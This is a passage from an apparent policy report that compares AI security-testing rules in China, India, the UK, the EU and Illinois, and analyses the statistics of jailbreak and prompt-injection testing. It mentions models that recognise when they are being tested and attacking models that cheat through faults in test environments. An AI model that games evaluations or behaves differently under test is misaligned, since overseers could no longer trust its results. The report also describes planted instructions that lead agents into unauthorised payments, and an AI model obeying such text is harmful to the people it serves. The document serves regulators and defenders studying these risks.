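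The questions the model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history, gender and health, so a developer can't pass with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. Adding a filter doesn't help either, because the 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any other processing. The 90% figure is in the main text of the standard. The number of questions and the refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference", which leaves an assessor some room to use another method.

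This mainly tests content, and only incidentally resistance to attack. The standard requires a model to refuse questions that "obviously" try to obtain illegal material, but someone attempting a jailbreak would disguise the request. An assessor could include disguised requests among the 2,000 questions, but is not required to do so, or to adapt a question after the model refuses it. A shop's AI agent could answer every question correctly and still pay a refund to a stranger who planted an instruction in a complaint.

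CSET's translators also read the standard as mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse. For that reason, they mostly translated the Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, as "safety."

Elsewhere, the standard requires providers to monitor what users type for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks, and to inspect their models regularly for backdoors. But the assessor checks this by reading technical plans, logs and records, so a provider with a well-written plan for detecting planted instructions could pass even if its detector missed most of them.

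The provider must also have a procedure for reassessing the model in-house after important updates. The standard sets no date for repeating the test, because the monthly deadline applies only to revising the questions. A provider could therefore revise its questions twelve times a year and test the model with them only once. The standard also doesn't specify how many questions must change each month.

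### What the 90% pass mark gains and loses

A numerical threshold makes the rule much easier to enforce. An official can reject a model that scores 88%, whereas a European authority might first have to argue about what an "appropriate" level of safety is. Developers also know what score they need before they pay for an assessment.

The main weakness is that a good average can hide a complete failure on one risk. Suppose only 50 of the 2,000 questions are about promoting terrorism, which is the minimum. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. If the model gave a dangerous answer to all 25 and answered everything else well, its score would be:

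(1,000 − 25) ÷ 1,000 = 97.5%

The refusal test might not catch the problem. It needs only 20 questions on terrorism out of 500, so a sample of 300 would contain about 12. A model that answered all 12 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of:

(300 − 12) ÷ 300 = 96%

It would pass both tests. A separate minimum for each risk would prevent this, at the cost of writing more questions on each one.

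Scores are also hard to compare, because the standard prescribes the subjects but not the questions. A model that scores 92% on one assessor's question bank may be safer than a model that scores 97% on another's. This matters more when providers assess their own models. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA's copy), the 2024 document from which the standard was developed, applies to providers that carry out their own assessments. The final standard also addresses providers, and is intended as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators.

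Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, along with universities and government institutes. Companies often help write technical standards, and they know what is feasible, but here they helped decide how strict the tests of their own models would be. CSET adds that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how often they replace their models.

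A legislature could not simply apply the 90% threshold to vulnerability testing. An ordinary user may never ask a question that a chatbot answers badly, but an attacker looks for an attack that works, uses it repeatedly and may publish it.

### India's yearly audits

India has no numerical pass mark for AI but is much clearer about when to test and who should do it. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), a government agency, issued its *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* on 25 July 2025. The guidelines say that an organisation should have its computer systems audited at least once a year, and that regulators of particular industries can demand more frequent audits. "Audit" here includes penetration tests and other simulated attacks.

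A major change requires another audit, which should happen before the change goes live. CERT-In's examples include moving to a new technology and changing a configuration in a way that affects sensitive data. Giving the furniture shop's agent access to supplier accounts would probably count as a major change. A minor change with little risk needs no audit, so the shop would have to decide whether rewording the agent's instructions was minor.

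*Cert-In Makes Annual Cybersecurity Audit Mandatory for Firms* (Aryan, 2025) called this the first such directive for India's private sector, but the guidelines themselves are less clear about whether the audit is mandatory. CERT-In describes them as binding on the organisations "covered under the relevant provisions" and cites a law that punishes anyone who disobeys its directions. But it also says that they are meant for organisations that are required to check their security or want to, and that the yearly audit "should" happen. Industry bodies can make this clear for the firms they supervise, as India's National Stock Exchange (NSE) does by telling its firms that they "shall follow" the guidelines.

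The rules on auditors are the strongest part of India's requirements. CERT-In keeps a list of approved firms and can send its own staff to join any of their audits. An auditor's pay should not depend on the result, and the firm may not use freelancers, interns or inexperienced new recruits. The client should tell only a few key employees about the audit in advance, so that nobody tightens security just for the audit. The auditor must send CERT-In information about the audit within five days of finishing it, and CERT-In keeps that information confidential.

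AI gets much less attention. The guidelines describe 26 types of audit, and they cover the AI audit in one sentence. That sentence includes "resilience to adversarial manipulation", so India's guidelines mention resistance to attack more directly than China's question bank does. An organisation may choose among the 26 types, but its yearly audit should cover all its information and communication systems. The shop's agent ought to be in scope simply because it is software.

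An auditor who wanted to test the agent would find little guidance. CERT-In recommends detailed testing guides for areas such as websites, mobile apps and cloud services, but its one sentence on AI does not specify how much access the auditor needs or how many attacks to try. It discourages testing with automated tools alone and warns auditors not to treat short lists of common flaws as a standard. A good auditor would therefore write new attacks for the agent, but a less conscientious one could spend the week on the shop's website and servers.

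Some of the rules fit ordinary software better than language models. Auditors must give each weakness a severity score and use a system called EPSS to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit it. EPSS covers publicly catalogued software flaws, so it will usually have no estimate if the auditor discovers that this agent obeys instructions in complaints.

CERT-In also advises developers to avoid changing an application's code after the audit certificate is issued, and to record a digital fingerprint of the audited version. The shop can follow this advice for its payment program but not for a model it rents over the internet, which the AI company may replace the following week. The certificate would still be valid for the shop's own code, even though the part most likely to follow a planted instruction had changed.

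After the audit, the organisation should repair weaknesses "at the earliest", and the auditor must return to check. The next audit report lists anything still unresolved as a repeat finding. The head of the organisation can accept a weakness instead of repairing it. Some such option is unavoidable for a language model, but the guidelines do not limit how much risk the head may accept on behalf of customers.

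### The British code and the European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025, specifically addresses attacks on AI systems. It gives indirect prompt injection and data poisoning as reasons AI needs its own code. It applies to "developers", who create or adapt AI models and systems, and to "system operators", who put them to use. The furniture shop would be a system operator, and also a developer if it built the agent itself.

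The code uses "shall" for its requirements and "should" for its recommendations:

| Provision | Who it applies to | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Test every model and system for security before releasing it | Developers | Shall |
| Test a system before putting it to use | System operators, with the developer's support | Shall |
| Re-run evaluations on a released model before using it | Both | Shall |
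| Use independent security testers with relevant skills | Both | Should |
| Pass test findings on to operators | Developers | Should |
| Test again after a major update | Developers | Should |

Under these provisions, the AI company would test its model and the shop would test its agent. This divides the work better than the EU's AI Act, under which nobody has to attack the shop's agent. Under the British code, developers should also check that a model's outputs do not give users "unintended influence over the system", which fairly describes the effect of a successful prompt injection.

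However, the code sets no pass mark, no testing schedule and no standard for how hard testers should try. The shop could therefore meet the requirement by having an employee send the agent five suspicious e-mails.

The code is better on weaknesses that nobody can fully repair. A developer that can't resolve a security threat must tell the system operator, who must tell the users. If the AI company admits that its model sometimes obeys planted instructions, for example, a shop using the model can limit what its agent may pay out. The code also requires organisations to give a system only the permissions it needs, and to publish a policy for receiving reports of vulnerabilities, so that outsiders like the researchers who found EchoLeak would know whom to contact.

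The government planned from the start to turn the code into an international standard through ETSI, a European body that writes standards for telecommunications and computing. In April 2025 ETSI (2025) published a technical specification with 13 principles and 72 more detailed provisions. A full European standard, EN 304 223, followed on 8 December 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* says the standard builds on the British code and on earlier British and American guidelines.

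ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the code's principle on testing under the same title, "Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation". National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. A companion document explains how to assess whether an AI system conforms. This could make the standard more useful than the code to buyers, because they can ask a supplier for an assessment instead of a general assurance.

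Neither text is a law. The code is voluntary by its own terms, so its "shall" binds only organisations that choose to follow it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares policy up to 15 August 2026, describes the United Kingdom as relying on its existing sectoral regulators. This suggests that Parliament had not made the code compulsory by then.

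Adoption by national standards bodies does not make EN 304 223 compulsory in the EU either. EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists no supported directive or regulation in its catalogue entry for the standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). A provider that follows the standard therefore should not expect the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard under the AI Act would bring.

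A contract can still make either document binding between two companies. The furniture shop could require its AI supplier to follow EN 304 223 and to pay compensation if it doesn't. A supplier that sells to thousands of small shops may refuse, but a bank or a government department has more bargaining power.

### Illinois audits developers against their own rules

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the Illinois law makes large developers publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million.

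Audits required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the findings. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's rules on frameworks and publication, describes any material deviations and examines the company's internal controls.

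This closes a gap in the Californian approach, because someone outside the company checks whether it keeps its promises. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outsiders will spend three weeks on jailbreak testing before each release. An auditor could ask for the contract, the dates and the results, and might discover that the testers had only three days. But if the developer promises only one afternoon of testing, the auditor can only confirm that the testing took place and perhaps recommend something better.

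The law doesn't require anyone to attack a model during the audit. It gives the auditor access to the "materials" reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law. It doesn't expressly mention access to the models themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to a company's systems and staff as well as its records. The developer may also require the auditor to read documents on its premises and take no copies, which is reasonable for trade secrets but slows careful work.

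The law defines catastrophic risk as narrowly as the FRONTIER Act does, so even an excellent audit could leave out a weakness like EchoLeak.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redactions.

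DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The developer must keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The law also exempts any unredacted reports the state holds from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit.

It makes sense to keep the details of an unrepaired weakness from the public, because attackers could use them, but keeping them from the state is harder to justify. If an auditor wrote that a safeguard against weapons requests fails under a particular jailbreak, the developer could remove the passage on cybersecurity grounds, and officials would learn only that it had removed something. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by having the verifier's report go to the company and the government at the same time.

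The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the framework. The law does not separately require the developer to carry out the auditor's recommendations, so those that go beyond the framework are not binding. Other states may build on the audit requirement. Virginia, for example, has told officials to study whether a system of independent verifiers would work.

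### How the four compare with a full testing duty

A testing duty should be judged by whether it would lead anyone to attack an AI system and repair the flaws they find. A rule can be precise on one point and still do little for security. Illinois sets an exact date for an audit that need not involve an attack, and China's precise pass mark applies to a different kind of test. India's guidelines and the British code both cover the furniture shop's agent, but the shop can ignore the code, and an Indian auditor might spend very little time on the agent.

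| Element | China | India | United Kingdom (voluntary) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Settled: mainly public generative AI services that can influence opinion | Partly settled: computer systems in general, with one sentence on AI | Settled: developers and operators of AI systems | Settled: by computing power and revenue |
| Timing | Partly settled: assessment for filing, and again after important updates | Settled: yearly and after major changes | Partly settled: before release and use, with a recommendation to repeat after major updates | Settled: yearly from 2028 |
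| Tester | Partly settled: often the provider itself | Settled: a firm on CERT-In's list | Partly settled: independent testers are only a recommendation | Settled: an independent auditor whom the developer chooses |
| Method | Settled for content, open for attacks | Open for AI | Open: "appropriate" testing | Open: the audit need not include an attack |
| Passing | Settled for content, open for attacks | Open for AI | Open | Open: the developer's own framework is the measure |
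| After a finding | Partly settled: prompt action, without a fixed deadline | Partly settled: repair and a follow-up audit, unless the head accepts the risk | Partly settled: security updates where possible, and warnings about what remains | Partly settled: a published summary, but no duty to follow recommendations |

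## Whether a test can give a result the law can act on

A pass mark for resistance to attack is harder to set than China's 90% pass mark for content. Before an official can fine a company or order a repair, the test result has to be reproducible by a second tester, comparable with results for competitors' systems, and representative of what real attackers could do.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

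Suppose the furniture shop's testers try 300 times to get a forbidden refund and fail every time. They might report a success rate of zero, but a system that gives way once in 100 attempts would still produce this result about one time in 20:

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three. After n independent attempts without a success, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. For 300 attempts that is 1%, and an attacker with 500 attempts against such a system would almost certainly succeed at least once:

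1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

Testers would need 30,000 failed attempts to bring the upper limit on an attack's success rate down to 0.01% per attempt. Even then, an attacker with 500 attempts could have a 5% chance of succeeding at least once.

An average can also hide very different risks. Suppose testers try 100 harmful requests on two chatbots, and 1% of the attempts on each one succeed. On the first chatbot, every request works about once in 100 tries. On the second, one request always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who tried each request 500 times would get about 99 of them past the first chatbot but only one past the second.

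In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate how much the chance of success varies between requests. They then use a small test with n attempts per request to predict the result of a larger one with N attempts:

share broken after N attempts = 1 − (1 − share broken after n attempts) × (n ÷ N)^α

The number α, estimated from the small test, determines how much extra attempts help attackers. If attackers break 40% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, they should break about 76% within 1,000. The method's predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

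A law could therefore set its limit at a realistic number of attempts without requiring anyone to run all of them. Setting the limit at one attempt would be risky. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, one attack technique was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the 15th. The prediction does not cover attacks that nobody has tried, because each value of α applies only to a particular combination of attack, model and judge.

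### Why adaptive attackers escape this arithmetic

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent and that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. An attacker who studies each refusal and changes the next attempt violates both assumptions. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, counts an adaptive sequence as one trial, however many steps it takes. If the shop's 300 attempts were ten such sequences of 30, they count as only ten trials, and the true rate could be as high as 26%.

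In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. Some attacks came from programs that learned from the target's responses, and others from more than 500 people in an online contest. The original evaluations of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences that relied on changes to the model's prompt, a standard set of known attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

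On a subset of the tasks, the people succeeded every time and a search program 69% of the time, but this compares one program with hundreds of people. The researchers deliberately ignored cost and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Some of their programs also had access to a filter's confidence that it had detected an attack. The experiment shows that someone could break these defences, but not how many real attackers would manage it.

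Newer models resist attacks much better, but adaptive attacks still succeed far more often than fixed ones. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Against Claude Fable 5, fixed disguises for a harmful request worked in 17 of 46,956 attempts, or 0.04%. A program that revised its wording after each refusal succeeded with 393 of 7,826 requests, or 5.0%. A tester who used only the fixed disguises would have reported less than a hundredth of the adaptive rate.

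### What two large contests found

Public contests let many people with different skills search for attacks that work. Zou and colleagues analysed one that ran in March and April 2025, in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios. The participants got every model to engage in every kind of forbidden behaviour. When the researchers tried their benchmark of successful attacks on 19 models, a single attempt succeeded in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 attempts, the attacks succeeded in nearly all the scenarios for most models.

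Models resisted attacks better in the later contest of 13 models described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted, but never broke Opus 4.5 in 24 of them. Some of the improvement may come from stricter rules for attackers, because in most scenarios an attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's reply.

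Successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. A company can't assume its testers have found every vulnerability because the final week of testing was quiet.

These rates also depend on the rules of the contest. The attackers could read the conversation they were interfering with and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages real attackers seldom have. But they had only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over several messages. The researchers warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use.

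### The best-defended models now take hours to break

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker can reuse it. But the time an expert needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In a December talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, described an increase from ten minutes to seven hours. The team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

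Test results differ widely between companies. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, combined known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-designed ones. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the dangerous requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
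|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The cost for the last two models is a statistical lower limit, because there were no successes from which to calculate an average. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, calls the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

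Penligent, a security company, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked the attacks the institute had reported. FAR.AI tested the released model and left out adaptive attacks, so its more favourable finding is compatible with the institute's. A company could truthfully publish either finding, but a buyer who saw only FAR.AI's would think the model much safer.

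### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Franco gave 6,840 apparent successes to five AI judges from different companies. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of them and the most lenient 66.5%. The number of judges who had to agree therefore made a large difference to the attack success rate:

| Judges who had to agree | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
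| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

With a legal limit of 5%, Opus 4.8 would pass under the strictest rule and fail under the other three. The weakest model also changes, from Opus 4.8 when one vote is enough to Fable 5.1 when three are needed. Fable 5 does best under every rule, so the comparison is still of some use.

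Errors matter most when real successes are rare. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test in which most of the reported jailbreaks were refusals that happened to quote the harmful request. It estimates that simple graders, which look for certain phrases, detect about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless answers. If 100 of 10,000 attempts really succeed, such a grader would report:

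(0.9 × 100) + (0.3 × 9,900) = 3,060 successes

That is a rate of about 31% when the truth is 1%, and 97% of the reported successes are false.

FAR.AI's grader is much better. Timm and colleagues compared it with human judgements of 600 responses and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If 100 of the same 10,000 attempts really succeeded, a grader with these error rates would count about 76 of them plus 228 false successes, giving a measured success rate of 3.0%. A company whose true rate was 1% could therefore fail a test with a limit of 2% because of the grader's errors alone.

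People could check every reported success, which would remove most of the false ones at some expense. They would also have to check a sample of the reported failures to estimate how many successes the grader missed. Human checkers don't fully agree either, but a law could at least require testers to publish their grader's error rates and keep the full responses in case of an appeal.

### Why a second test can give a different answer

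*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) tested repeatability by having four AI models each attack the same computer system 100 times. The system had ordinary software flaws and never changed. Success rates for two of its three services ranged from 42% to 92%, depending on the model and the service. One of the models, a version of Claude Sonnet, broke into all three services in 61 runs and into none in 31. A single test with this model would therefore have had nearly a one in three chance of producing a clean report on a vulnerable system.

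Language models add randomness of their own. Many attacks that succeeded in the later contest failed when repeated on the same models. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a success rate applies only to the session in which it was measured, and that an auditor may not be able to reproduce it. They suggest averaging over repeated sessions, which gives a steadier number, although an attacker needs to succeed in only one session.

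The developer may also have replaced the model by the time anyone checks. On the same requests, Franco's results were worse for Fable 5.1 than for its predecessor, Fable 5, though part of the difference may come from the attacking model, which Franco also had to replace between the two rounds. But requests that endangered children succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 when the attacker revised its wording. A single overall score would not have shown that improvement, and a certificate for Fable 5 would have been a poor guide to how Fable 5.1 behaved.

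Tools and instructions matter as much as the version. In the later contest, attackers succeeded 16.2% of the time when Gemini 2.5 Pro operated a computer through its screen and 8.9% when it called software tools directly. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 1.1% and 0.6%. None of these rates would apply to the furniture shop's agent, which has its own instructions, tools and filters. A test result used in law therefore has to be tied to the exact configuration tested, and it should lapse when someone changes that configuration in a way that matters.

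### Tests that developers and models recognise

Training against known attacks can make a model look much safer than it is. One of the defences Nasr and colleagues examined was MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. It let through 2% of the attacks in a well-known public test, but 96% of adaptive ones. Its developers may have been honest, since such training is sensible, but the public test couldn't show whether the model had learned anything more general than resistance to known attacks.

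A test's result also depends on which model the attacks were collected from. In the later contest, none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a relatively weak model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. A regulator who built a test from the attacks that were easiest to collect would overestimate the security of the strongest models.

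Zou and colleagues plan to keep their ranking of models private and update it through new contests. Secrecy would be harder to maintain under a law, because a company that faces a fine is entitled to see the evidence against it. A regulator could publish the method in advance, keep the attacks secret until after the test, then give them to the company and stop using them. That would be fair, but somebody would have to pay for new attacks for each test.

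Models can also recognise tests. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. This matters less for vulnerability testing than for tests of a model's own intentions, because an agent that refuses a request that looks like a trick has done what its owner wants. But the result can mislead if the test contains clues that a real attack would lack. If every invented customer of the furniture shop has an address ending in "example.com", the agent may refuse during the test and then comply with a real attack. Testers can reduce this risk by copying the style of real complaints and checking whether the result changes when they remove the clues.

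A related problem affects tests in which an AI model acts as the attacker. UK AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of models' hacking abilities. An attacking model might break in through a fault in the test environment, in a way that would be impossible in the real system, so testers have to check how it got in.

### What a pass mark can still do

Suppose a law allows three successful attacks in 300 attempts, or 1%. A system with a true rate of 2% would pass about 15% of the time by luck. If its owner could run the test five times and submit the best result, its chance of passing would rise to about 55%. To prevent this, the law would have to make companies register each test in advance and report every result.

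The law would also have to specify the test conditions and the grading rule, perhaps drawing on the acceptance criteria in the draft European standard prEN 18282. Even then, the test result would measure only resistance to one collection of attacks.

A pass mark is still useful for rejecting bad systems. Timm and colleagues propose a "Minimal Standard" on this basis. Developers would have to make their models resist known and easily found jailbreaks, using defences that other companies already have in their products. A model that fails is weaker than it needs to be, whatever the exact success rate of the attacks, though a better attacker may still jailbreak a model that passes.

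The law could reflect this difference by letting a failure trigger a repair order or exclude a model from government contracts, while a pass would give the company no protection in court and no right to advertise its system as secure. FAR.AI suggests using its standard in public procurement. Companies would dislike a test that can only hurt them, but roadworthiness tests for cars work in much the same way, since a driver whose car passed last month is still responsible for its brakes.

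### Measuring the effort an attack takes

Instead of the success rate, testers could measure the time or money an attacker needs, which is easier to relate to risk. If finding a way to trick the furniture shop's agent costs €5,000 and each refund brings in at most €200, the attacker needs at least 25 refunds to break even. The shop might notice before then, or could set a weekly limit that makes the attack unprofitable. This reasoning doesn't work for a biological weapon, because the attacker isn't looking for a profit.

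The effort required also varies with the kind of misuse. Davies reported that one kind took five hours and another ten minutes, because companies had concentrated their defences on biology. A law would need a separate figure for each kind of harm.

A law that measures security by the effort an attack takes would also need to specify whose effort counts. FAR.AI's $58 figure assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and an attacker without them would first have to build something similar. The effort required can also fall suddenly. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. And once someone publishes a working jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. Effort is probably the best single measure of progress, but a figure more than a few months old should be given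 little weight.

### Comparing a system with its earlier version

If the same testers use the same attacks and the same grader on two versions, many of their errors affect both results equally, so the comparison is more reliable than either result alone. A comparison can also reveal trade-offs. Timm and colleagues found that the number of universal jailbreaks for biology in the expert set fell from ten in Grok 4.3 to zero in Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four fields stayed about the same or rose.

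A legal standard of "no worse than before" would let a company with a terrible first version improve for years and still sell something dangerous. It would also give a company no credit for starting with excellent security, and could discourage large improvements because the next version would have to match them. A comparison is more useful for deciding when to require a fuller investigation before release, such as when resistance to attacks has clearly fallen. The testers should add new attacks each time, or the developer will learn to resist only the old ones.

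### Requiring a written argument

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions it depends on. UK AISI published an example for safeguards against misuse in May 2025.

The furniture shop might claim that no stranger can take more than €500 a week through its agent. Its evidence would include attacks on the agent and direct tests of the payment program. One assumption would be that the agent has no other way to pay. If the shop gave the agent access to supplier accounts, that assumption would be false and the shop would have to revise its case.

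A safety case suits AI systems well because it doesn't require the model to be unbreakable, and it ties the test results to a measurable harm. But the company writes the argument, and an official needs time and expertise to find a weak step in it. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork.

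A safety case would be harder to fake if the law required certain evidence, including the results of adaptive attacks by people who didn't write the case. A fixed minimum set of tests using known attacks could catch the worst systems cheaply, and the safety case could be used to assess the rest. This would give officials less certainty than a single number, but it would better reflect what tests can establish. When a small shop uses an agent, the agent's supplier would have to write most of the case.

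### What evidence would settle the question

An experiment could show whether test results are repeatable enough for a law to rely on. Chemistry laboratories regularly analyse identical samples to see whether they get the same answer. A regulator could similarly give ten independent teams the same fixed versions of several AI agents, with the same time and access, and compare their verdicts. If nine of the ten teams usually agreed on which agents failed, a legal threshold would be defensible, but if the result depended mainly on the team, a fine based on one team's report would be hard to justify.

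Even if results agreed, researchers would still need to show that the tests measure real risk. They would have to follow systems in use for a year or more and see whether those with better results suffered fewer successful attacks. They would also have to allow for attackers concentrating on widely used products and for attacks that nobody notices. The contests and the FAR.AI tests did not include such a follow-up.

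Knowing whether cheap tests predict the results of expensive ones would also help, but the evidence is mixed. On the two weaker models in FAR.AI's test, random and expert attacks did best in the same fields, but all of those attacks were fixed in advance. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, a near-zero result against known attacks did not predict how a defence would perform against adaptive ones.

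According to UK AISI, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still working on best practice and open questions when it met in Seoul in July 2026. A legislature that doesn't want to wait for that work could require companies to report their tests and successful attacks in a common format, and postpone setting a pass mark until researchers have compared the tests with the attacks.

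## Whether required tests lead to repairs

A security test protects people only once someone repairs the flaws it finds. Banks, businesses that take card payments and medical device makers already work under rules that require such tests. Their experience is the nearest thing to evidence about a testing duty for AI, although the rules date from before language models and mostly concern ordinary software.

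### What British regulators keep finding

Since 2014 the UK's financial regulators have run CBEST, a programme in which specialists attack the live systems of a bank, insurer or other important financial firm, imitating a hostile state or a criminal gang. According to the Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a firm takes part when a regulator asks it to, when it volunteers and the regulator agrees, or after an incident. The guide sets no fixed interval between tests. The firm hires accredited companies to research its likely attackers and carry out the attack, and only a few senior people know about the test. Afterwards the firm completes a plan for repairs, and the regulator supervises the work.

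The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) reports 469 successful tactics in 13 assessments, an average of 36 each. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as weak passwords, unpatched systems, poorly separated networks, administrators with more access than they needed, and staff who fell for deceptive messages. The Bank's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) lists nearly the same weaknesses.

Each report covers only the firms in that year's cycle, so the reports don't prove that firms ignore their results. A bank that did badly in 2024 may have repaired everything. But the sector still has basic faults after a decade of testing. Neither report gives the share of weaknesses that firms repaired or compares break-ins at tested and untested firms, so CBEST's effect on security remains unmeasured.

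The Bank warns that weaknesses recur because a quick fix often leaves the underlying problem in place. For example, a firm might change the one password that testers stole but still let staff store passwords in spreadsheets. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it trains its model to refuse only the testers' exact wording.

### The EU's procedure for large financial firms

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires the EU's more significant financial firms to undergo a similar attack at least every three years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out how to run the test and requires it of the most important banks, the largest insurers, the main trading venues and payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year, unless the authority decides that a particular firm doesn't need it. By June 2026 authorities had notified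 around 80 banking groups, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026). The ECB, the euro area's central bank, may change how often the banks it supervises must test, according to its guide (2025).

The procedure is much more exact than anything in the AI Act:

1. Testers attack the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks, without the knowledge of the staff who defend them.
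2. They report to the firm within four weeks of finishing.
3. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the defenders write their own report, and both sides replay what happened.
4. The authority checks that the two reports are complete.
5. Within eight weeks of the authority's confirmation, the firm submits a summary and a repair plan.

For each weakness, the plan must give the root cause, the repair, who is responsible, the expected completion date and the risk of doing nothing. But the firm can take 18 weeks to submit the plan, plus the time the authority needs for its check. The regulation sets no deadline for finishing the repairs and doesn't require a second attack. DORA itself requires firms to verify internally that they have closed every gap.

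The firm also receives a certificate, called an attestation. DNB, the Dutch central bank, describes it as proof that the test met the quality requirements. A bank could therefore hold a valid certificate while many of the weaknesses found by the test remain unrepaired.

Eighteen weeks may be tolerable for a bank's network, but an AI company could replace its model in that time. The replay would still be well worth copying, because the furniture shop's staff would learn more from watching a planted instruction pass through their agent than from reading that 7% of attacks succeeded.

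It is too early to know whether firms do better in their second DORA test than in their first.

### Spending rose where supervisors followed up

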